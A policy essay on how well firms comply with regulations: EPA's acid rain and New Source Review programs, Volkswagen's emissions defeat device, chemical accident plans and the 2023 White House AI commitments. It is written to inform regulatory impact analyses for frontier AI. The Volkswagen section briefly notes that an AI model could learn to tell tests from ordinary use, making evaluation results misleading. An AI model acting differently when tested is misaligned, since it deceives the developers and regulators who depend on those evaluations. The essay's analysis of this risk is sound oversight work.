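EPA began targeting older coal units in 1996. On November 3, 1999, the Justice Department filed seven lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity* (2000). By 2012 EPA had investigated 831 coal units and alleged violations at 467 of them, or 56%. Giles reports that of the 25 largest coal-fired power companies in 2005, EPA sued 16 and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued two more, for a total of 72%.

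Both figures count accusations, and federal courts sometimes disagreed with EPA about whether a project needed a permit. EPA also chose which plants to investigate, starting with older ones, which would normally make the rate too high. But it investigated about 81% of the coal units that were running in 2010, so this can't have distorted the rate much. If EPA had investigated the remaining units and found no violations, it would have accused 45% of all coal units. If it had found violations at all of them, it would have accused about 65%.

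The 56% is still not comparable with the Acid Rain Program's 99%, which is a figure for a single year. A unit counts toward the 56% if its owner skipped one required permit at any time over decades. If 3% of units had skipped a permit each year, more than half would have skipped at least one after 25 years. An analyst could call that 97% annual compliance, but that would be misleading, because a unit that skipped its controls in 1985 was still polluting without them in 1999. In another respect, the 56% understates noncompliance, because some of the units that EPA didn't accuse had never made a major modification and so had no duty to violate.

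The first 22 enforcement settlements took an average of seven years each and covered 263 units. The owners agreed to install controls costing about $12.8 billion and to pay about $80 million in penalties, or roughly $3.6 million per settlement. The penalties were less than 1% of the cost of the controls, most of which the owners would have had to buy anyway if EPA was right about the law.

An owner could therefore save money by delaying, even if it expected to lose the case eventually. At a discount rate of 7%, putting off a $500 million purchase for seven years saves about $190 million in today's money. This estimate leaves out legal fees, which would reduce the savings, and the years between the overhaul and the start of the case, which would increase them.

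Giles thinks that suing violators one at a time made sense only because there were few of them and the health benefits were enormous. The lawsuits took up much of EPA's enforcement work for two decades. GAO reported that the settlements would cut sulfur dioxide emissions by 1.8 million tons a year, more than twice what all US power plants emitted in 2022. Pollution controls installed late still prevent the pollution that would have followed, but late compliance with a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe might come after the catastrophe, since a developer can release several generations of models in seven years.

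EPA later ended the initiative as a national priority. EPA's *Former National Compliance Initiative* credits regulation and enforcement with an 89% reduction in coal plants' sulfur dioxide emissions since 1999. Much of this reduction also appears in the Acid Rain Program's record, so crediting each rule with the full decline would be double counting.

### The industry's defense

The companies replied that the rule was too unclear to follow, and they had a point. State officials and industry representatives told GAO that the case-by-case approach made it hard to know when a project needed a permit. Federal courts disagreed about whether industry-wide practice or the individual unit's history determined if a repair was routine. In 2003 EPA tried to settle this with a rule that automatically exempted some replacement work, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2006. The 2003 rule also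 weakened EPA's own lawsuits, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *New Source Review Rule Change Harms EPA's Ability to Enforce* (2004).

*New Source Review* (2006), a paper from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, makes a stronger version of the defense. It argues that EPA had departed from Congress's mandate since 1989 by trying to make existing plants install controls meant for new ones. EPA's campaign also began almost twenty years after Congress created the permit requirement, so a utility could reasonably have thought the agency accepted its interpretation.

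But the uncertainty doesn't explain why owners so rarely asked their state agencies for advice before starting work. Some officials told GAO that such requests were uncommon because many owners feared the regulator would interpret the rule differently and require expensive controls. A senior EPA enforcement official also pointed out that utilities routinely use models to forecast demand, so they had the tools to work out which emissions came from a project. Small companies with few lawyers should have been the most confused, yet the lawsuits reached most of the largest companies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since EPA concentrated on large plants.

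The rule was probably unclear, and many companies probably took advantage of that. An economist who assumed in a regulatory impact analysis that every modified plant would install controls would have overestimated the benefits by a wide margin, whether the owners were cheating or sincerely mistaken.

### Violations of other environmental rules

Giles, whose criticism of impact analyses starts from this evidence, doesn't think New Source Review is an exceptionally bad rule. She finds serious violations at 25% or more of facilities under nearly all the environmental programs that have compliance data, and rates of 50% to 70% are not unusual.

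Her best evidence comes from the few programs where someone measured the actual compliance rate. In the early 2000s EPA inspected random samples in three sectors. About 34% of organic chemical makers were violating hazardous-waste rules, 49% of makers of ethylene oxide (a toxic gas) were violating air rules, and 61% of cities with combined sewers were violating water rules. These figures include minor violations. EPA then dropped the method because it was too expensive.

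The country's roughly 7,000 largest water polluters must report their own discharges, so EPA has data on nearly all of them. Between 72% and 75% reported at least one violation each year from 2013 to 2021, and for many years the share with serious violations was between 20% and 25%. That share is slightly below her general figure, although some polluters may not have reported everything.

Other evidence also shows that violations were widespread. Companies with more than 95% of US oil refining capacity, including ExxonMobil, Chevron and BP, reached settlements with EPA over air pollution, as did nine of the ten largest cement makers. This weakens the idea that famous companies comply. It may also undercut the argument about reputation, because a violation does little harm to a company's reputation when all its competitors have committed it too. But these figures count a company if EPA pursued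 it over any of its plants, so they don't show what share of plants were in violation at a given time.

Inspection results are even easier to misread, as with the lead-paint rule. In an example from Giles, a state has 1,000 facilities, inspects the 100 it considers most suspicious, and finds violations at 25. The statewide violation rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 92.5%, depending on how many of the 900 uninspected facilities have violations. For many programs, EPA has no idea what the rate is.

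### Why the two rules had different results

The same companies owned the plants under both rules, so their size, fame and corporate culture can't explain the difference. Giles attributes it to the design of the rules.

| | Acid Rain Program | New Source Review |
|---|---|---|
| What decides compliance | Tons emitted against allowances held | Whether a project was a major modification |
| Who decides first | A monitor and a simple comparison | The company |
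| What EPA receives | Emissions data every quarter | Usually nothing, unless the company applies for a permit |
| If information is missing | The company must assume high emissions | EPA may never learn of the project |
| If the company violates the rule | Automatic penalty and a lower limit next year | Investigation, then years of negotiation or litigation |
| Typical way to comply | Cheaper coal, scrubbers or bought allowances | Controls that can cost over $100 million per unit |

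The last row complicates her explanation, because complying with the Acid Rain Program was also much cheaper, partly because it was well designed, with trading that let owners choose the least expensive method, and partly because of luck with the price of coal. A later rule on mercury from power plants also had continuous monitors and high compliance, but it too was far cheaper than EPA had expected. So these cases can't show whether close monitoring would have produced 99% compliance with a rule that cost each company a billion dollars. The monitors did make violations easier to find, though. EPA used the Acid Rain monitors to look for violations of New Source Review, because a plant whose emissions dropped and then rose sharply might have shut down to install new equipment.

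California tried a similar trading system for air pollution, called RECLAIM, with continuous monitors, electronic reports and high estimates for missing data, but it worked less well. The facilities differed too much for one method of calculating emissions to work for all of them, and equipment broke down early on. The state ended up auditing every facility every year, and without automatic penalties it had to pursue each violation separately.

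An AI rule would be harder to design than either system because no instrument can measure the chance of a catastrophe the way a monitor measures sulfur dioxide. Duties to publish are easy to check, but a duty to add safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough would work more like New Source Review, especially if the developer set that threshold itself.

The closest comparison in Giles's book for the easily checked duties is EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. About 8,000 large facilities must report their emissions each year on a standard electronic form, and EPA's software rejects incomplete reports. The agency contacts facilities that seem to be missing and publishes the names of those that don't comply. Noncompliance averaged less than 2% over eight years. The program doesn't limit emissions, though it seems to have led some companies to cut theirs. Increases at facilities that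 don't have to report may have canceled out those cuts. An analyst could use this record to justify assuming nearly full compliance with a similar rule for frontier developers, but not to estimate that rule's benefits.

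## Diesel emissions tests and chemical accident plans

To estimate a rule's benefits, an analyst also has to know how much harm compliance prevents. Proposed rules for frontier AI would mostly require developers to test their models or to write and follow safety plans. US regulators have imposed both duties on other industries for decades. Carmakers must test a car's emissions before selling it, and chemical plants must write plans to prevent accidents.

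### How Volkswagen passed the emissions test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog and damage lungs. Carmakers have to show that each model's emissions stay under a limit during a laboratory test, in which the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds. Because the sequence never changes, regulators can compare cars, but carmakers also know exactly what the car will have to do.

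From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognize an emissions test. The software tracked speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running, and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers. The car ran its emissions controls at full strength when the readings matched a test and turned them down the rest of the time. US law bans such software, which regulators call a defeat device.

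Engineers at West Virginia University found the gap by testing cars on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), they fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California. One route was a highway into Los Angeles, three were in cities, and one climbed a mountain road. The engineers identified the cars only by letter, but Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, later named them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

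On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. When California's air regulator ran the standard test in its own laboratory, both cars passed. The Jetta emitted about half the limit and the Passat less than 40% of it.

The engineers had checked for innocent explanations. They scanned the cars' computers and found no fault codes, and none of the cars was old enough for its emissions equipment to have worn out. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between Los Angeles and Seattle, the Passat averaged six times the limit, but it stayed under the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control on, so its equipment was evidently able to control emissions.

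These emissions were high even by older standards. Thompson and colleagues list a limit of 0.07 grams per mile for the cars they tested and 0.60 for cars under the previous federal rules. The Jetta emitted 1.05 grams per mile on its best route, 15 times the newer limit.

### Who noticed, and what changed in testing

EPA also required manufacturers to test some used cars and tested a few dozen a year itself, but neither program found a problem. Both used the same kind of rollers, so a bigger inspection budget would only have produced more passing results.

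The discovery came from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group following up reports that European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily on the road. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000, a little over a third of the researchers' proposed budget. In Thiruvengadam's summary, serendipity "played a major role."

Thompson and colleagues published their results in May 2014. When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software fix, but California retested them and found little improvement. The company admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels. By then it had been selling the cars for about seven years. It later agreed to US settlements worth up to $14.7 billion. Whoever approved the software presumably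 thought the chance of paying such a large penalty was tiny.

Within days of the admission, EPA told manufacturers that it might run additional tests for defeat devices under normal driving conditions, so a carmaker can no longer be sure which test its cars will face. The European Union went further and required road tests with portable instruments for the approval of new models from September 2017, although at first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

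European regulators were preparing their road test before Volkswagen's cheating was discovered. ICCT (2014) combined the American measurements with European ones, covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips in total. Most of the European data came from members of the working group drafting the new test. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the latest European limit. Regulators therefore had evidence that laboratory results were misleading, and were acting on it slowly.

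The argument over the older European cars continues. ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* compares results from official tests, independent tests and roadside sensors for diesels approved before the road test existed, and flags models with suspicious emissions. Some of these cars turn down their emission controls in ways the manufacturers openly describe. Recent rulings by the EU's top court imply that many of these strategies are also defeat devices, so carmakers and regulators had disagreed for years about what compliance meant.

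### What a passing result is worth

Volkswagen broke the law, but EPA's records showed that it met the limit, so an analyst working from those records would have put its compliance rate at 100%. The resulting error in the estimate can be large when there are few firms. Suppose five carmakers sell the same number of cars, all of which emit 0.60 grams per mile, and a new rule lowers the limit to 0.07. If all five actually meet the limit, emissions fall by 88%. If one cheats and its cars emit 1.05 grams, emissions fall by only 56%, even though all five pass the laboratory test in both cases.

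A test that the regulated firm can recognize shows what a product can do when the firm wants it to pass. It is much weaker evidence of what the product does the rest of the time. Repeating the test or hiring an independent laboratory to run it doesn't solve this problem. California's regulator was independent, and the cars passed there too. Road testing worked because the software couldn't distinguish it from ordinary driving.

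The case is poor evidence of how common cheating is, since Thompson and colleagues warn that their conclusions apply only to the three cars they drove. It also does not show that honest firms' test results are worthless. The BMW met the limit on most routes, roughly what a regulator would hope for from a car that had passed in the laboratory.

A BMW emitted about ten times the limit on a mountain road. A car can do that without cheating, because the laboratory test has no steep climbs and engineers design for the test. Even an honest firm's test results can therefore overstate the benefit of a rule, by an amount that depends on how much of real use the test covers.

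Frontier developers also know when they are testing their own models. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected the emissions test, but an AI model can learn during training to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone at the company intending it. An honest developer could then report a misleading result.

### Rules that require a plan

In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. Six years later Congress told EPA to write regulations that would prevent chemical accidents "to the greatest extent practicable." EPA issued most of them in 1996, and they make up its Risk Management Program.

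EPA's chemical accident program covers more than 11,000 facilities, including oil refineries, chemical factories, water utilities, food plants and farm suppliers. No single piece of equipment would make all of them safer, and EPA can't measure a plant's chance of exploding. So the agency requires each facility to study its hazards, then write and follow its own safety plan. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) uses the term "management-based" for policies like this, which try to change how a firm manages itself. AI developers' safety frameworks are plans of the same type.

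The argument for management-based rules is that a plant's managers know far more about its dangers than a regulator does. But that knowledge also lets them write a plan that looks thorough and omits hazards that would be expensive to fix.

Under EPA's program, a facility that holds more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must work out what would happen in a worst-case release and review its accidents over the past five years. It must also run a prevention program, prepare for emergencies with local responders, and send EPA a summary called a risk management plan. The duties come in three levels. The lightest applies where a worst-case release would not reach the public and no recent accident has had effects off the site. The strictest covers much of the chemical industry and is nearly identical to a standard that OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, issued in 1992. Facilities at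 the upper two levels must audit their own compliance every three years.

A facility can file a risk management plan and still be dangerous. In 2013, an explosion at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The company had sent EPA a plan for its ammonia tanks, with a release of ammonia gas as the worst case. But the material that exploded was ammonium nitrate, which the rule didn't require the plan to cover because it is not on EPA's list.

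### Ten years of changing one duty

Since then EPA has repeatedly changed its mind about how much a plan should require. The most expensive dispute is over safer technology, which includes storing less of a dangerous chemical or replacing it with a milder one. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to weaken the program, recounts the changes.

| Rule | What facilities must do about safer technology |
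|---|---|
| 1996 | Nothing specific |
| 2017 | Paper, petroleum and chemical plants study the options and document which are practical |
| 2019 | Nothing specific, because EPA withdrew the 2017 duty |
| 2024 | Petroleum and chemical plants study the options, and the riskier ones adopt at least one safeguard |
| 2026 proposal | Only new processes at the strictest level need a study, and nobody has to adopt anything |

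Under the 2017 version, a plant could find a safer process, record that it was practical, and comply fully without adopting it. The 2024 version closed this gap for refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in one common process, plants within a mile of another petroleum or chemical plant, and plants with a recent accident.

Of the costs that the 2026 proposal would remove, EPA attributes about $46 million a year to the studies and about $169 million a year to the safeguards themselves, at a 3% discount rate. An analyst who assumed full compliance with a duty to study would be right to expect the $46 million in costs but would have no grounds for expecting any of the safeguards.

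### How EPA counted the accidents avoided

When it issued the 2024 rule, EPA estimated that accidental releases from the program's facilities cost society more than $540 million a year, but it didn't estimate what share of this the rule would prevent. Its main example of such an accident was a 2019 explosion at a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, which forced 50,000 people to evacuate and did $153 million of damage to property off the site. Under the new rule, the plant would have had to adopt at least one safeguard, which EPA said "may have mitigated or prevented the accident."

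The 2026 proposal to withdraw the provisions has the same gap. EPA estimates that withdrawal would save $235 million to $240 million a year, but in its summary of the benefits it gives no dollar figure for the accidents the provisions might have prevented. EPA asked the public to comment on its assumption that cheaper versions of the rule would bring lower benefits and more expensive versions higher ones. This assumption ranks the alternatives by cost but doesn't help decide whether any of them is worth its cost.

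The summary doesn't give a compliance rate either, so the agency apparently assumed full compliance. It had no estimate of effectiveness that it could have multiplied by a more realistic rate.

By the published figures, the 2024 provisions cost about $240 million a year and accidents cost about $540 million, so the provisions would have to prevent roughly 44% of the damage to pay for themselves. That would be hard, because only some plants had to adopt safeguards. If the plants that bore the costs caused half of the damage, they would have to prevent almost nine-tenths of their share. The case for the provisions looks weak if only ordinary accidents are counted.

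The $540 million is based on accidents that have happened, but Congress created the program because of the Bhopal disaster. Suppose there is also a 1-in-200 chance each year of a chemical disaster that would do $50 billion of damage. That adds $250 million to the expected annual cost of accidents and lowers the break-even share from 44% to about 30%. Nobody knows the true probability. It could be ten times higher or lower, which the accident records can't rule out, and an error that large would determine whether the program's benefits exceed its costs.

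### Whether accidents have become rarer

Reportable accidents at the program's facilities fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of facilities also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, so the rate dropped by about 41%, from about 12 accidents per thousand facilities to 7. EPA argues in the 2026 proposal that many facilities must already have had successful prevention programs.

The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA employees, objects in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that the figures come from before the main provisions of the 2024 rule applied to anyone. The group adds that 335 accidents in those ten years had effects beyond the facility. It is right that the decline can't show whether the 2024 provisions would work, since most of them don't apply until May 2027. But the decline does matter for the baseline, because if accidents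 were going to keep falling anyway, a new rule has fewer left to prevent.

The cause of the decline is also unclear. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, credits the program. Its *ACC Calls on EPA to Change Course on Problematic Changes to RMP* puts the fall in chemical incidents at nearly 80% since the program began. That figure compares conditions before and after a rule, which EPA tells its own economists not to do. Over the same period, OSHA enforced its own standard, plants replaced old equipment, and the association ran a voluntary safety program called Responsible Care, any of which could explain part of the fall.

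By contrast, *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that chemical releases that injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50% in recent years. The two counts may cover different facilities and years. Accidents could also become rarer overall while those that hurt people become more common.

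New Jersey should have offered a better test, because its state law has required plants to consider safer technology. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates in places with such programs were no lower than the national rate, and it cited this to justify withdrawing the 2017 duty. By 2022 it had decided that New Jersey's numbers, between zero and two accidents a year in the relevant industries, were too small to support a conclusion. The later view is better, because a real effect would be hard to distinguish from luck in numbers this small. If a state would normally have ten accidents in a decade and its law cut them to five, chance alone would produce five or fewer about 7% of the time even without the law.

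EPA published the proposal on February 24, 2026, and a law firm's note, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), still described it as a proposal on August 7. Besides the changes on safer technology, EPA proposed to loosen the 2024 rule's requirement for an independent audit after a single accident. It would either drop the audits at once or keep them for ten years, only for facilities with two or more accidents in five years. The audits account for at most $7.5 million a year of the proposal's savings, so they are one of the cheaper ways to find out whether facilities follow their plans.

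### Bennear's study of pollution planning laws

The best-controlled evidence on management-based rules is about pollution. During the 1990s, 14 states required manufacturing plants to study how they used toxic chemicals and write plans for releasing less, generally without setting a limit that plants had to meet. States without such a law could serve as a comparison group, which the Risk Management Program lacks because it applies nationwide.

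Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tracked the releases that about 31,000 plants reported each year to a federal inventory. Releases were falling nearly everywhere, so she looked at whether they fell faster at plants under planning laws than at plants elsewhere. They did, and releases at plants under the laws were roughly 30% lower than they would have been without them. These plants were also more likely to change their production to create less waste.

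The gain lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded. A likely reason is that planning identifies cheap improvements, and plants run out of them. A regulatory impact analysis that assumed a steady 30% effect for ten years would overstate the benefit. If the effect was 30% for six years and then zero, the ten-year average would be 18%.

Later work mostly agrees on the direction of the effect. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper from Brandeis University, uses the different start dates of federal and state pollution-prevention programs to estimate their effects. It reports that the programs reduced toxic releases, although it covers a broader set of programs than Bennear did, including many voluntary ones.

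All of these results rely on plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a related Brandeis paper, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that studies its chemicals carefully may discover releases it had been missing, in which case the planning laws worked better than the figures suggest. It may also learn which substances it doesn't have to report and switch to those. The Volkswagen case is a reason to take that possibility seriously, though a 30% effect across thousands of plants is hard to explain by misreporting alone.

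### From routine releases to catastrophes

Bennear measured an outcome that occurs at every plant every year. A manager who writes a plan to use less solvent can see by the end of the year whether it worked, and the company saves money by buying less. A plan to prevent an explosion that might happen once in a century saves nothing in a normal year, and a manager who ignores it will probably never find out that it was needed.

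Minor and catastrophic failures can also have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, which was subject to both EPA's program and OSHA's standard. A panel that BP set up afterward concluded that the company had mistaken its improving rate of personal injuries for a sign that its processes were safe. Fewer slips and falls were almost no evidence that an explosion was less likely. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it got better at stopping small, frequent misuse and concluded that a catastrophe had become less likely.

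Companies also have too little reason to prevent the very largest accidents, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If an accident would do $100 billion of damage and the company is worth $20 billion, four-fifths of the loss falls on other people. The damage from ordinary toxic releases seldom comes near a company's worth.

The results would also take too long to observe. Suppose an industry would have a catastrophe every 50 years on average, and a rule halves that risk. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is about 82% without the rule and 90% with it. Those chances are so close that regulators would have to wait generations for evidence that the rule works.

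This evidence does not prove that planning fails to prevent catastrophes. If Bennear's plants improved because managers had to look at hazards they had been ignoring, the same could happen with rare hazards. But Bennear measured her 30% where results were visible and improvement often paid for itself, so it is better used as the optimistic case for an AI planning rule, with zero as the low end of the range, than as the central estimate.

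The 2026 proposal justifies many of its cuts by citing a lack of "specific data" showing that a provision has reduced or would reduce accidents. Regulators can reasonably ask for such data on common accidents, which leave records. But no such data can exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a regulator who insisted on them would reject every rule meant to prevent one, whether useless or excellent.

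## The 2023 White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden White House that they would test their AI models, protect them from theft and report on them. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on September 12, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple was the last to sign, and the White House announced its signature on July 26, 2024, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

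The commitments are useful evidence for an analyst because they gave the leading developers a single written list of duties with no legal penalty for breaking them. The companies therefore decided for their own reasons whether to comply.

### What the companies promised

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to red-team their models, having people inside and outside the company try to make a model do harmful things. These tests would cover weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems and models that copy themselves. The companies also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They would reward outsiders who reported weaknesses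 and make it possible for users to tell when audio or images came from AI. For each major new model, the company would publish a report on its abilities, limits and safety tests. The companies also agreed to study risks to society such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

The commitments had no enforcement mechanism. The White House called them a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

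The scope was also narrow. In July 2023, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that never overtook GPT-4 would have had no model it had committed to test. For the September signers, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

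Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signers, for a total of 480 judgments. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company has security controls specific to the weights, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it.

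A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly because they thought it fairer to let companies control their scores by deciding what to publish. They counted only information available by December 31, 2024. For indicators about a specific model, they used the company's flagship at that date, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores are therefore almost two years old and cover models that the companies have since replaced.

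Two of the researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. Wang and colleagues call 75.6% substantial agreement, but two people who each said yes at random about half the time would agree on about 50%. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments, which is probably right, since reasonable people can differ over whether a company is "empowering trust and safety teams."

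### What the frontier developers scored

The average score was about 52%, based on the scores in Wang and colleagues' charts. They report 53% in the revised paper and 54% in the abstract of the conference version. Most of the difference comes from Palantir. The appendix gives it three points by default for protecting model weights, on the grounds that it doesn't build frontier models, while the charts give it none. The same three points explain why the average for protecting weights is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body of the paper.

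OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, had the lowest, 13%. The overall average mixes companies that train the most capable models with companies like Adobe and Salesforce, which mostly sell other software. The four signers that are frontier developers in the sense used so far, OpenAI, Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Meta (67%), averaged 77%, much higher than the overall average. xAI signed the 2024 commitments on safety frameworks but never signed the 2023 ones.

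Wang and colleagues divide the companies slightly differently, by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its six members, those four plus Microsoft (73%) and Amazon (67%), averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

| Commitment | Indicators | All 16 companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 83% |
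| Sharing information | 4 | 50% | 88% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% | 42% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | 75% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 82% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 75% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 50% |

The 17% for model weights is eight points out of a possible 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Google and Amazon one each. The other 11 companies scored zero, but Meta is the only frontier developer among them. Meta had released the weights of its flagship, Llama 3.3, for anyone to download, so those weights did not need protection from theft, but it would still have had to protect any unreleased models.

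### Undisclosed or undone

A zero means the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. The company may have done nothing, or done the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything.

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, because a detailed account of how they guard their weights would help a thief, but they can reveal that a program exists without describing how it works. Each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company, and Anthropic earned its point on insider threats because its published safety policy indicated that it had an insider-threat program. OpenAI got a zero on the same indicator, but the source listed beside that score is an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees," so OpenAI was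 probably at least building a program.

The four frontier developers received 28 zeros between them. The researchers found essentially nothing for only about a quarter of these, and for the rest they found something that fell short. For example, Google's technical report described red-teaming for many risks but not for the effects of letting a model use tools. Meta said it intended to set up insider threat detection but gave no evidence that it had.

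Recalculating the scores can show how much they depend on the treatment of zeros. One method counts a zero as a failure only on the seven indicators for public reporting, where silence itself breaks the promise, and assumes that the company did everything else without disclosing it. This gives the highest score consistent with the published evidence, but it is too generous because some of the other promises make little sense in secret. A program to teach the public about AI has to reach the public, and a reward for reporting flaws would attract no reports if nobody knew about it.

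A narrower version gives companies the benefit of the doubt only on matters they normally handle in private: red-teaming, information sharing, protecting weights, and the authority given to trust and safety staff.

| | Every zero is a failure | Private work counts as done | Everything except public reporting counts as done |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 90% | 93% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 87% | 100% |
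| Google | 77% | 90% | 97% |
| Meta | 67% | 87% | 93% |
| Average of the four | 77% | 88% | 96% |
| Average of all 16 | 52% | 77% | 92% |

The true figure for the four developers is probably between 77% and 88%, if the points they did receive are sound. The companies' ranking also depends on the assumption. Meta is 16 points behind OpenAI in the first column and only three points behind in the second.

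Compliance is most uncertain for the duties most relevant to catastrophic risk, which are red-teaming, sharing information and protecting weights. The four developers earned 29 of the 40 possible points (73%) on the ten indicators for these duties. All 11 missing points concern things a company could have done privately, so actual compliance could be as high as 100%. For protecting weights alone, it could be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

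### Points that came too easily, or not at all

Some points were easy to get, so the first column is not a true minimum. Companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images. Anthropic got four points this way, and without those indicators its score would drop from 80% to 77%. Every signer earned a point for information sharing by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for outside red-teaming by taking part in the same public contest.

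Where a commitment was vague, Wang and colleagues credited a company for a constructive step even if it was also doing something that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse material. Every point depends on the company's own account of what it did, so a company that misrepresented its conduct, as Volkswagen did with its emissions, could still earn points.

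At least one scoring rule was stricter than the commitment, which lets a company either set up a new reward program for reporting flaws or add AI to its existing one. Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate indicators, so Google and Meta each lost a point for taking the second. If either option had counted as full compliance, the average for this commitment across all 16 companies would have been 50% instead of 34%.

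These errors partly cancel out and are small compared with the uncertainty about undisclosed work. But they show how much a compliance rate depends on someone's reading of a vague text. Power companies and EPA litigated this problem for two decades.

### The companies' accounts and the recommendations

Eight of the signers, including all four frontier developers, had published or discussed what they were doing to meet the commitments. Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these accounts. Meta argued that it had shared information about risks by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. The researchers credited this as public reporting, but counted information as shared only if it went beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its program of rewards for reporting security flaws, but did not say that the program covered its AI systems.

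In both cases the researchers have the better argument. Meta's reading would let one document satisfy two commitments, making the commitment on sharing redundant. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its promises beside what it has done to meet it, but noted that such a page doesn't prove the promises were kept.

The scoring method Wang and colleagues describe has no step in which a company could correct its score or supply missing evidence. Such a step would have been the easiest way to resolve some of the unknowns. A year earlier, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven signers what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, and less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and public reporting.

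Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- The text should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- Each promise should fit the company making it, since it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to secure its model weights.
- The public should be able to check, for example through a report from each company six months after signing.

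The last would help a binding rule most, because anyone can spot a missing report, but it would not show whether a company's security is adequate. A regulator would need confidential access to judge that, which the researchers don't propose.

### Why 52% is not a compliance rate

Most of the companies behind the 52% figure would not be subject to a rule on frontier developers, so 77% would be a better starting point for a regulatory impact analysis. But neither figure can be used as a compliance rate.

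Companies faced no fine for breaking the commitments and could ignore most of them without anyone being able to tell. A binding rule with mandatory filings would change those incentives, so companies would probably do more and would certainly disclose more. The lead-paint rule shows that a legal duty is not always enough by itself, but companies just as large and well known as the AI companies complied almost completely with the acid rain program.

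The compliance rate also depends on how it is calculated. If compliance means scoring 100%, the rate is zero, because no company did. Weighting the eight commitments equally, instead of the 30 indicators, lowers the average for all 16 companies to 48%. Neither weighting reflects how much each duty matters. Google earned a point for funding AI lessons in schools, which offset the point it lost for publishing nothing about how it secures the weights of its Gemini models.

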